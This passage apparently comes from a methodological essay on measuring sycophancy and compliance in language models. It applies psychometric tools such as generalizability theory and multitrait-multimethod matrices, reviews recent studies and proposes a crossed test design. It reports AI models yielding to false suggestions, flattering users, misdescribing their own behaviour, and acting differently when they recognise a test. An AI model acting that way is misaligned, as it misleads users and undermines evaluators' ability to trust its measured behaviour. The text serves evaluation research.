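The strength of a model's knowledge could create more limited correlations. Even if expert opinions and emotional appeals affected models through completely separate directions, a model with a strong preference for the right answer would resist both better than a model with a weak preference. De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, mainly strengthens this preference. Overall, it usually made large models more resistant to pressure but could make small ones less resistant.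 Differences in this preference could make models rank similarly across many kinds of pressure on factual questions. They would not directly affect overpraise, because a model can know the right answer and still flatter the user.

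## Dividing variation among model, domain and situation

A study that varies the model, the domain and the kind of pressure can estimate how much of the variation in compliance comes from a model's general tendency to comply, how much from the domain and how much from the pressure. Correlating two tests at a time cannot separate these sources. Psychologists developed methods for separating them during a long dispute about whether people have general traits.

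### The dispute over traits and situations

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with apparently no risk of being caught. Children who were dishonest in one situation were only slightly more likely than others to be dishonest in another. Theodore Newcomb watched 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp and found similarly little consistency in their extraversion. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued from decades of such results that broad traits are a poor guide to what someone will do in a particular situation.

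Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are too unreliable to reveal a trait. Many passing influences affect any one act, but they tend to cancel out in an average. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) reports that people's averages were stable even though their single responses were rarely consistent, based on 3,512 occasions sampled from the lives of 42 people.

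If single acts have an average correlation of r, the average of k acts has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.20, the average of 20 acts has a reliability of 0.83, so even a weak tendency can produce a dependable average.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, agreed that averages are useful but objected to treating all other variation as error. A child who is aggressive only when criticized may have the same average as one who is mildly irritable all the time. They described a summer camp study in which observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how each child behaved in five situations, such as when a peer teased them or an adult praised them.

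The researchers then compared each child's behaviour with the average for that situation. One child was much more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than others when a peer approached in a friendly way. This if-then profile recurred in a separate sample of occasions, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two samples. For another child, the correlation was 0.49. With only five situations, neither correlation is strong evidence alone, but if such profiles were just noise, the average correlation across children would be about zero. Mischel and Shoda concluded that the profiles are a stable part of personality.

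*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reviewed research that measured how much people differ in their reactions to the same situations. These differences were very large for anxiety, personality traits, leadership and task performance, among other things. The same kind of study could determine whether such differences are also large for compliance in language models.

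### Crossing models, domains and pressures

Suppose researchers test 20 separately trained models in four domains: factual questions, moral advice, financial advice and feedback on users' work. They apply three kinds of pressure: an expert's opinion, the user's insistence and a majority view. Every model faces all 12 combinations of domain and pressure, with 30 items per domain and five replies to each prompt. This produces 36,000 replies, plus the replies to neutral versions of the prompts. A model's score for a combination is how much more often it gives the suggested answer under pressure than in response to the neutral version.

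We can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + domain + pressure + model×domain + model×pressure + domain×pressure + model×domain×pressure + error.

The terms joined by × are interactions, which measure departures from what the simpler terms predict. Suppose the overall average is 30%, one model averages 10 points above it, and feedback on users' work averages 20 points above it. We would expect that model to score 60% on feedback. If it averages 45% across the three pressures, its model×domain term for feedback is −15 points.

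Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each term varies. These estimates are called variance components, and the three hypotheses about compliance differ in which components they predict will be large.

| Large component | What it would mean | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models yield more than others nearly everywhere | One general tendency |
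| Model×domain | Models rank differently in different domains, whatever the pressure | Several separate tendencies |
| Model×pressure or model×domain×pressure | Each model has its own weak points, which recur | Stable profiles |
| Domain, pressure or domain×pressure | All models yield more in some situations | None of the three |

The repeated replies are needed to separate the three-way interaction from noise. If a model replies only once to each prompt and unexpectedly accepts an expert's moral advice, we can't tell whether it would do so consistently or did so by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies generalizability theory to AI systems that other models grade, uses three runs for this reason.

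Researchers also need to choose the scale carefully, because an interaction that leaves the models' ranking unchanged can nearly disappear on another scale. Suppose two models yield on 5% and 10% of factual questions, and overpraise in 40% and 60% of replies. The second model is more compliant in both domains, but the gap grows from 5 points to 20, which is a model×domain interaction. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of compliant to non-compliant replies, the gaps are 0.75 and 0.81, so little interaction remains. A large interaction in percentages may arise only because all models are close to zero in one domain.

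### How much an average depends on the general tendency

Suppose such a study finds these variances, with scores written as proportions:

- Model: 0.02
- Model×domain: 0.03
- Model×pressure: 0.01
- Remainder: 0.04

The remainder combines the three-way interaction with sampling noise. We can ignore the terms for domain, pressure and domain×pressure here because they raise or lower every model equally.

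If we test the models in one domain under one kind of pressure, the differences between their scores have a total variance of 0.10. General differences between models account for 0.02 of this, a share of 0.20. Testing more domains and pressures leaves the general part unchanged but averages out the rest:

share = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03/D + 0.01/P + 0.04/(D × P)),

where D is the number of domains and P the number of pressures. With four domains and three pressures, this is

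0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0075 + 0.0033 + 0.0033) ≈ 0.59.

| Domains | Pressures | Combinations | Share due to general differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 0.74 |

This share is called the generalizability coefficient. Like reliability, it runs from 0 to 1, but a high value means the ranking should hold in new domains and under new pressures, not just when the same test is repeated.

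Tripling the number of domains helps more than tripling the number of pressures because model×domain is the larger interaction. The coefficient for 36 combinations is lower than Epstein's reasoning might suggest. The formula for averaging acts gives 0.90 when k is 36 and r is 0.20, but it assumes that each act comes from an entirely new situation. Here the 36 combinations reuse 12 domains and three pressures, so a model's quirks in one domain or under one pressure affect several scores.

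Collecting more replies to the same prompts would help much less. Even if the whole remainder were sampling noise and we eliminated it, the share for one domain and one pressure would rise only from 0.20 to 0.33.

### Why a dependable average can miss single cases

With 12 domains and three pressures, the average is a fairly dependable measure of general compliance. But it would still be a poor guide to how a model responds to one new kind of pressure in one new domain. The expected correlation is

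√(0.74 × 0.20) ≈ 0.39,

so the average would account for only about 15% of the variation in that single score.

Suppose one model is generally more compliant than another by one standard deviation, which is 14 percentage points in this example. If the other terms vary roughly normally, the more compliant model will score higher in a randomly chosen combination only about 64% of the time. Its average over all 36 combinations will be higher about 88% of the time. Mischel and Shoda similarly note that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but that knowing this is not enough to forecast the weather on a particular day.

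A test predicts compliance better when it shares a domain or type of pressure with the situation of interest. In this example, two scores from different domains and different pressures have a correlation of 0.20. The correlation rises to (0.02 + 0.01)/0.10 = 0.30 if they share a pressure, and to (0.02 + 0.03)/0.10 = 0.50 if they share a domain. A company that wants a model to review essays would therefore learn more from one test on essays than from one on factual questions, even if compliance is partly general.

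### Repeated occasions

The same person may respond differently on Monday and on Friday. Latent state-trait models divide a score into a lasting trait, a state specific to one occasion, and measurement error. Researchers need at least two tests on each occasion to separate the state from error.

For example, suppose scores on each test have a variance of 0.05. Two tests on the same occasion have a covariance of 0.035, and two tests on different occasions have a covariance of 0.02. Only the trait persists across occasions, so its variance is 0.02. The state adds 0.035 − 0.02 = 0.015, and error makes up the remaining 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015. The trait therefore accounts for 40% of the variation, and the state and error for 30% each.

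Unlike a person, a language model does not vary from day to day on its own. If it receives exactly the same text twice with the same weights, nearly all the difference between its replies is sampling noise. To study states, researchers need to vary what comes before the question, and they should keep different sources of change separate.

System prompts are easy to vary, so researchers could test each model with the same ten prompts and add a model×prompt term to the equation. But if a respondent is defined as a model with a fixed system prompt, changing the prompt creates a new respondent.

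Conversation history can also have a large effect. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about their intentions and then tested their behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a new one. For each model, they correlated the results of the two arrangements across about 54 combinations of sampling settings and prompts. The average correlation was 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty and −0.02 for sycophancy, with one Qwen model at −0.96 for sycophancy. The questionnaire remained in view in only one arrangement, so this was not a simple retest. The correlations were also calculated within each model, so they do not show whether the models kept their ranking.

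An update changes a model's weights and may change the trait itself, so researchers should record the exact version and analyse each version separately. If they treat an update as another passing state, a product will look inconsistent when its developer has actually replaced the model.

Sampling noise may also differ between models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports a variance of 1.4 across repeated runs for GPT-4o's conscientiousness score and 14.6 for Llama 3.1 8B's neuroticism score. These are different traits on different questionnaires, so the figures are not directly comparable, but researchers should still estimate noise separately for each model.

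*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of combining states with noise. The researchers scored three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological scales and found that about 74% of the variation was within people. They interpret this as evidence that states matter more than traits, but their calculation counts measurement error as part of the state. They give several reasons why noise is probably not the main cause, such as the similar results from two scoring methods. However, the two methods' scores for the same posts on the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06, so much of the 74% could still be noise.

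*Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes this as a study of language-model behaviour, but the 74% figure is for posts written by people. No published study seems to have fitted a latent state-trait model to compliance in language models.

### Testing whether a profile recurs

To test whether a model has a stable if-then profile, researchers can divide the items into two sets with no questions in common. In each set, they calculate the model's score for each situation and subtract the average score of all the models, which removes any pattern the models share. In this invented example, the model yields to experts on 50% of the factual questions in the first set, compared with an average of 30%, so its first entry is +20.

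| Situation | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, expert's opinion | +20 | +12 |
| Facts, emotional appeal | −5 | +2 |
| Moral advice, expert's opinion | +5 | −3 |
| Moral advice, emotional appeal | −10 | −15 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.84. The model's overall level does not affect this figure, so a model that yields more than others in every situation will not automatically appear to have a stable profile. With only four situations, the correlation could easily be due to chance, so researchers would need more situations and would have to average the result over many models.

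Researchers should also compare each model's profile in the first set with the other models' profiles in the second. If the correlations between models are as high as those within models, the profiles are not distinctive. A simple check is to shuffle the model names in the second set many times and see how often the shuffled data match the first set as well as the real data do.

The items must be new. If a model doesn't know the answers to several of the factual questions that come with an expert's opinion, it will probably yield on them both times, and its profile could repeat for that reason alone. Researchers should also change the wording of the pressure. Otherwise, they may mistake a stable reaction to one sentence for a reaction to experts in general.

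Some studies have checked whether other kinds of profile recur. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured 20 dimensions of behaviour in nine models as they made their own decisions, gave advice or carried out tasks. A model's profiles in these settings correlated at 0.76 on average, with correlations ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that questionnaire profiles changed between Chinese and English but were still distinctive enough to identify the model. These results make stable profiles of compliance plausible, but neither study tested for them directly.

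### Variance components in published studies

Kriegmair and Wulff divided variation in this way for the word ratings described earlier. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied generalizability theory to behaviour closer to compliance. It tested six models on sycophancy, social bias, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises how a model works on a task).

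One scaffold divided each question among several copies of the model, most of which did not see the answer options. On average, it changed the rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.2 percentage points, but the rate fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. An average effect near zero can therefore hide large model×situation interactions.

The generalizability coefficient for overall safety was 0.25, based on the five models with complete data. The model×benchmark interaction was the largest source of variation, accounting for about 59% of the total across all random terms. Gringras estimated that testing 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Tripling the benchmarks alone would raise it to about 0.50, so the extra scaffolds would add very little.

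Three of the four benchmarks measured something other than compliance, so this result is not evidence against a general tendency to comply. A very compliant model might do badly on the sycophancy test and well on the test for unnecessary refusals, which would lower the coefficient. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, largely because it rests on only five models. With five models, the standard error of the variance of their averages is about 71% of that variance, compared with about 32% for 20 models.

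In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used generalizability theory to study models' preferences about matters such as shutdown and memory loss. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, using five question formats and asking each question five times. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models depended on the question format. The coefficient was 0.35, and raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

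Hung standardised the scores for each model within each format, which removed any general difference in how willing models were to accept the outcomes. The result therefore concerns only the shape of each model's profile. Compliance may depend less on format than preferences do, but a profile measured in only one format could largely reflect that format.

### A calculation for five models under pressure

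*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the crossed design for compliance. The researchers tested five models on questions about images, covering mathematics, pathology, clock reading and social stereotypes. They suggested a wrong answer using one of five kinds of pressure: a bare statement, the user's belief, the user's conviction, a claim of authority or a social consensus. They applied the pressure either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure.

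Their analysis left out the model×pressure and model×domain interactions, but the published rates of adopting the wrong answer are enough to estimate some of the components of variation. The table shows how much each contributes to the differences between models. It also gives the results without Grok 4.2, which adopted the wrong answer in 37% of cases when the pressure came with the question but only 11% when it came afterwards.

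| Component | All five models | Without Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 54% | 72% |
| Model×timing | 29% | 6% |
| Model×pressure | 8% | 11% |
| Remainder | 9% | 12% |

(The percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Models that gave way to one kind of pressure usually gave way to the others, which fits a general tendency to yield on these questions. All the models except Grok also responded fairly consistently to the two timings. These shares are rough estimates because there were so few models. The models also faced partly different questions, because each had answered different ones correctly at the start.

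All five pressures involved someone endorsing a specific wrong answer, so they may be more alike than the pressures in other studies. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) examined how models' rates of giving way correlated across a more varied set of pressures. The correlation was 0.74 between correction by an expert and an emotional appeal, but −0.51 between mimicry and authority. This spread suggests a larger model×pressure interaction than in the calculation above.

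The calculation also averages over the four subjects, so it cannot show how large the model×domain interaction is. There are signs of an interaction in the judges' ratings of whether each model's reasoning gave way. When the pressure came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini both had an average rate of about 44%, but on the pathology images Claude's rate was 76% and GPT's was 60%. Claude therefore probably gave way less than GPT on the other subjects, unless the two models' questions were divided very differently among the subjects.

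## Combining several traits and methods in one study

If every test in a study is multiple choice, a model's habits with that format will look like part of its tendency to comply. To detect this problem, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed treating every test as a combination of a trait and a method. They argued that researchers need at least two traits and two methods to tell whether scores reflect the trait or the method.

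### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose researchers measure two behaviours, yielding to leading questions and shifting answers after negative feedback. They measure each once by multiple choice and once in free conversation, where a reader decides which answer the model settled on. Each model then has four scores, which give six correlations across models. The multitrait-multimethod matrix groups these correlations by whether the two scores share a behaviour, a method, or neither. The table shows three invented sets of results.

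| Pair of scores | In common | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding by choice, yielding in conversation | Behaviour | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Shifting by choice, shifting in conversation | Behaviour | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Yielding by choice, shifting by choice | Method | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Yielding in conversation, shifting in conversation | Method | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
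| Yielding by choice, shifting in conversation | Neither | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shifting by choice, yielding in conversation | Neither | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pattern 1 suggests a general tendency, because models that yield more on multiple-choice questions also shift more in conversation. In pattern 2, scores for the same behaviour agree across methods, but scores for different behaviours are only weakly related, so yielding and shifting look like separate tendencies. Pattern 3 suggests an artefact of the method, because scores agree only when the method is the same, as they would if some models handled multiple-choice questions oddly.

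A researcher who used only multiple choice could not tell pattern 1 from pattern 3, because the correlations would be 0.65 and 0.70. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case in which interviews with 57 people gave a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes towards fathers and bosses, which looks like a general attitude to authority. When a checklist measured one attitude and the interview measured the other, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.19. The 0.64 alone would therefore have been misleading, although a weaker general attitude remains possible because the checklist was unreliable.

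Real results are usually mixed. Suppose the average correlation is 0.30 for pairs of scores that share neither behaviour nor method, 0.55 for pairs that share only the behaviour, and 0.50 for pairs that share only the method. If the influences add up and are equally strong in all four scores, a general tendency accounts for 30% of the variation, tendencies specific to yielding or shifting account for 55 − 30 = 25%, and method accounts for 50 − 30 = 20%.

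The 30% includes anything else that affects all four scores, such as how much the models know. The methods also need to differ substantially, and a conversation that ends with "A or B?" hardly differs from a multiple-choice question. Yielding and shifting need to be measured with separate questions, because otherwise the same first answers count towards both.

Whether something is a trait or a method depends on the purpose of the study. A habit of saying yes is a nuisance in a test of factual yielding, but another researcher might want to measure it. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, therefore give traits and methods equal status in the matrix. Their example uses 18,047 students and five measures, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects. A study of compliance could similarly use domains such as facts and feedback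 in place of methods.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the matrix to evaluate language models, with changes such as paraphrasing and translation as the methods. But its table pairs each method with only one trait, so a study that followed it would have no same-method correlations between traits to compare.

### A matrix for simulated users

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected the necessary correlations in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, although for simulated users rather than assistants. Language models played both 75 well-known people and fictional characters and 200 anonymous users, each reconstructed from a single conversation in one of two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. The researchers measured six personality traits, including respectfulness and assertiveness,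 with a questionnaire, a set of scenarios with fixed choices, and open questions whose answers an AI judge scored.

The study applied three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The correlation between two measures of the same trait had to be significantly above zero, higher than correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

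| Personas | Average correlation for one trait across methods | Comparisons meeting all three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known people and characters | 0.73 | 68% |
| WildChat users | 0.69 | 75% |
| LMSYS users | 0.61 | 63% |

For the well-known personas, 99% of the comparisons met the first criterion, meaning that a trait measured by one method correlated with the same trait measured by another. Only 71% met the third. In the other 29%, a different trait measured by the same method correlated at least as strongly. Respectfulness met every criterion in every comparison, while creative imagination met the third in only 18%.

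Each correlation is across characters played by one model, so it shows how consistently that model follows a description, not how models differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own response style may also contribute to the correlations.

### Self-reports and behaviour

Self-reports have been poor guides to how models differ, so a questionnaire may be a weak second method, though a convenient one. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours such as sycophantic agreement and excessive refusal. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Their answers formed five highly reliable factors, including deference and guardedness.

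Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. On average, people's ratings of the models had a correlation of 0.51 with the judges' ratings, but only 0.09 with the self-reports (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Two kinds of self-report, direct statements and short scenarios about the same behaviours, also ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

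The evidence about deference is weak. Models' descriptions of their own deference had a correlation of −0.10 with people's ratings, but those ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and the interval for the correlation ran from −0.54 to 0.23. The result for guardedness is more informative because people rated it more reliably (0.62), and the correlation was still −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

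A study that used only AI judges could have missed part of this gap. Self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a researcher who relied on the judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked for this trait.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-reports can predict behaviour when both come from the same conversation. In a conformity test modelled on Asch's, the average correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was 0.47 within one conversation and −0.07 across separate conversations. For honesty, the averages were 0.67 and 0.53.

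The questionnaire may have influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. When the researchers asked models to evaluate a policy, the models tended to adopt it without being told to. Giving the models character descriptions made their self-reports more stable, but the correlation for sycophancy across conversations only reached 0.09. These correlations are again within single models, not between them.

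### What factor models can show

When a study includes many tests, researchers usually fit factor models instead of comparing correlations one by one. A one-factor model explains all the correlations with a single tendency. A correlated-factor model has one tendency for each domain, and these tendencies can be correlated. A bifactor model has a general tendency that affects every test, plus a separate tendency for each domain that is uncorrelated with the general one.

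Suppose there are three domains with two tests each. Tests from the same domain have a correlation of 0.60, and tests from different domains have a correlation of 0.36. One factor cannot reproduce both figures, but the other two models can:

- Correlated factors: each domain's tendency accounts for 60% of the variation in its tests, and the tendencies correlate at 0.60. Tests from different domains should then correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.
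- Bifactor: the general tendency accounts for 36% of the variation in each test and the domain's own tendency for 24%. The correlation is then 0.36 between domains and 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 within them.

Both models fit perfectly, so more data of this kind could not show which was right.

A one-factor model can also fit perfectly when no single cause affects all the scores. Suppose skill at spotting errors affects factual yielding and overpraise, training for warmth affects overpraise and moral advice, and training to hold a position affects moral advice and factual yielding. If each cause accounts for 30% of the variation in the two behaviours it affects, all three correlations between the behaviours will be 0.30. A single factor that accounts for 30% of the variation in each behaviour reproduces these correlations exactly.

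Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Cartography* how misleading fit can be. They fitted several structures to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on six capability benchmarks, then tested how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting.

| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of left-out answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
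| One factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

(The first measure is RMSEA. The second is AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

The structure that fit the data best predicted new answers much worse than the ordinary bifactor model did, and the structure that fit worst predicted them as well as any other. Flexible structures could also fit well after the researchers randomly shuffled which benchmark each question belonged to. A structure that fits shuffled data can fit almost anything, so its good fit to the real data is only weak evidence that the structure is correct.

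Psychologists have found a similar problem with bifactor models. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* describes simulations from several areas of psychology in which fit statistics were biased towards bifactor models. *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology* (2023) also identifies shortcomings in the usual fit statistics and proposes other criteria.

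Even if compliance tests share a general factor, that factor may reflect something other than compliance, such as model size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten capability benchmarks among 156 models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that such factors often stand in for model size. Kearns reviews an earlier study of 29 models in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

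Capable models may resist many false suggestions simply because they know the answers. Suppose two compliance tests have a correlation of 0.50 with each other and −0.60 with capability. The correlation among equally capable models would be

(0.50 − 0.60²) / (1 − 0.60²) ≈ 0.22.

More than half of the apparent general tendency would then come from capability. Testing a model only on questions it has already answered correctly helps, but may not remove the connection entirely. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, models tended to abandon correct answers more often in the languages where they had been more accurate at first. If lucky guesses were the only problem, we would expect models to abandon correct answers less often in those languages.

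### Why models are a difficult sample

Marsh and colleagues studied thousands of students, but there are far fewer independent developers of language models. Although public leaderboards list thousands of models, Hardy and colleagues point out that many are modified or merged versions of a few originals. An earlier study cited by Kearns started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

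Suppose a study has 40 models, four from each of ten developers, and models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.60 on each of two tests. If the tests are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them will be about as uncertain as it would be with

40 / (1 + 3 × 0.60²) ≈ 19

independent models. One developer can also shape a factor. In Contreras's study, the verbosity factor changed substantially when the analysis left out OpenAI's four models, while most factors survived the removal of any developer.

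Models from different developers are not fully independent either, because they learn from much of the same text. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research in which behavioural traits passed between models through apparently unrelated training data. If these influences made all models similarly compliant, researchers would have little variation to study, even if a general tendency existed.

Kearns also warns that the available models may not represent any stable population. Developers may release only models that do well in internal tests, and models change quickly. Either could distort a study of compliance. If developers held back models with high total sycophancy, the released models that yielded a lot would have to flatter less, which could create a negative correlation between yielding and flattery. If developers gradually reduced every kind of sycophancy, mixing old and new models would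 create a positive correlation.

Scores near zero or the maximum cause a different problem, because models may differ so little that chance hides the differences. Suppose models yield on about 2% of questions on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With 100 questions per model, the sampling error in each score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so reliability is only about 0.34. Raising it to 0.80 would take nearly 800 questions per model. Stronger pressure or harder questions would usually separate the models more efficiently.

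A single AI judge can also make unrelated behaviours appear correlated, as may have happened in Keough's audit. Contreras found that the AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Using several judges solves the problem only if they don't share the same bias.

### Hidden suggestions and recognised tests

In people, direct and indirect suggestibility were almost unrelated, but the tests for them also differed in subject matter. A study of models can keep the subject matter the same and vary only how openly the suggestion is made. For a bridge that opened in 1937, an open suggestion would be "I'm sure it opened in 1932," and a hidden one would be "Who cut the ribbon when it opened in 1932?" In both cases, a later question about the year can show whether the model accepted the false date.

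A model might accept the hidden date because it overlooked the mistake, not because it deferred to the user. Researchers can check this by asking a fresh copy of the model to look for mistakes in the same question. They can count the acceptance as deference only if the copy finds the mistake.

How open a test is also affects whether a model recognises it as a test. Contreras cites evidence that models give socially desirable answers to questionnaires, and that more capable models do so more. A model that recognises a compliance test might likewise resist more firmly than with an ordinary user.

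If some models recognise that they are being tested, compliance could falsely appear to be a general tendency. Suppose scores on two tests are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half the models recognise both tests and comply 20 percentage points less as a result, the correlation between the tests rises to 0.50. If models recognise only the multiple-choice tests, only the correlations among those tests rise, as in pattern 3.

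To measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers can copy each conversation after the model has replied and ask it in the copy whether the conversation was a test. Asking in the original conversation could change the model's later answers. Researchers should also ask about real conversations with users, because a model that calls every conversation a test is not distinguishing tests from real use.

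Models may also have seen published tests during training, so Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reworded a personality questionnaire. They tested every combination of five versions of the items, five sets of instructions, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders, 2,500 in all. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, gave broadly similar answers in most of them. Nearly all of the 77 outliers combined numerical labels and a descending answer order with Arabic or Chinese. The researchers could have missed this pattern if they had varied one feature at a time.

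### A protocol for testing the three hypotheses

The following design would test about 30 models on yielding and shifting in four domains. For each item, the model would give an answer, such as a date, a judgment of who is in the wrong, a grade for an essay, or a decision on whether to go ahead with a request.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Respondents | 30 separately trained models from at least 15 developers, with fixed versions and no system prompt |
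| Domains | Facts, moral advice, feedback on work, and requests that call for caution |
| Pressures for yielding | Hidden suggestion, open suggestion from the user, open suggestion from an expert |
| Pressures for shifting | Criticism from the user or an expert, with no answer named |
| Methods | Multiple choice and free conversation |
| Controls | Neutral questions, neutral repeats, and suggestions towards opposite verdicts |
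| Items | 60 for yielding and 60 for shifting per domain, each divided into two sets of 30 |
| Repeats | Five new conversations for each version of an item |

This comes to 24,000 conversations per model, or 720,000 in total. The researchers should first pilot the items on other models, so that they can replace any on which almost all models give way or almost none do.

The researchers subtract the rate for neutral questions from the yielding score and the rate for neutral repeats from the shifting score. On factual questions, they should report accepted corrections separately from accepted errors.

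In the free conversations, AI judges should only identify the model's verdict, not rate how sycophantic it sounds. One judge can score yielding and another shifting, with neither judging models from its own developer. People should check a sample of the judges' scoring for every model and domain.

Comparing scores from the two sets of items within one method shows how reliable the scores are. When researchers compare methods, they should take the multiple-choice scores from one set and the conversation scores from the other. If both scores came from the same items, the methods could agree because a model doesn't know particular facts. The hypotheses then predict different correlations across models.

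| What the two scores have in common | General tendency | Separate tendencies | Stable profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| The domain or the behaviour | About as high | High for at least one | Near zero |
| Both the domain and the exact pressure | About as high | Little higher | High |

(Every comparison is between different methods and different items.)

If measures correlate highly within a method but not between methods, that would suggest an artefact of the method. The results could also combine the patterns in the three columns, and the differences between the rows would then show roughly how much each tendency contributes.

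These averages are a safer basis for the main analysis than a factor model. Contreras's factors were reliable, but with 25 language models, the formal tests of their structure showed poor fit. Factor models with a factor for every trait and every method are even harder to estimate. Marsh and colleagues report that they often fail to produce a valid solution, even with simulated data designed to suit them. The researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole developers rather than individual language models.

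A general tendency should also predict behaviour that the main tests left out. The researchers could collect the models' replies to work submitted without a request for praise, and have people rate the replies for flattery on the scale from Rehani and colleagues. The average of each model's factual, moral and request scores should then predict which models flatter most. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* explains that a bifactor model may have no unique solution for such predictions when the tests are equally related to its factors, so a simple average is preferable here.

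Before collecting data, the researchers should decide what would count as support for a general trait. They might require an average correlation of at least 0.30 between scores that share neither a trait nor a method, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The correlation should also remain clearly positive after adjustment for capability, release date and test recognition, and when any one developer's models are excluded.

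Even with 30 independent models, estimates of the correlations would be quite uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, and an observed correlation of zero would have one from about −0.36 to 0.36. Averaging many pairs of scores would narrow these intervals somewhat, but a result near zero might still be compatible with a weak general tendency to comply.
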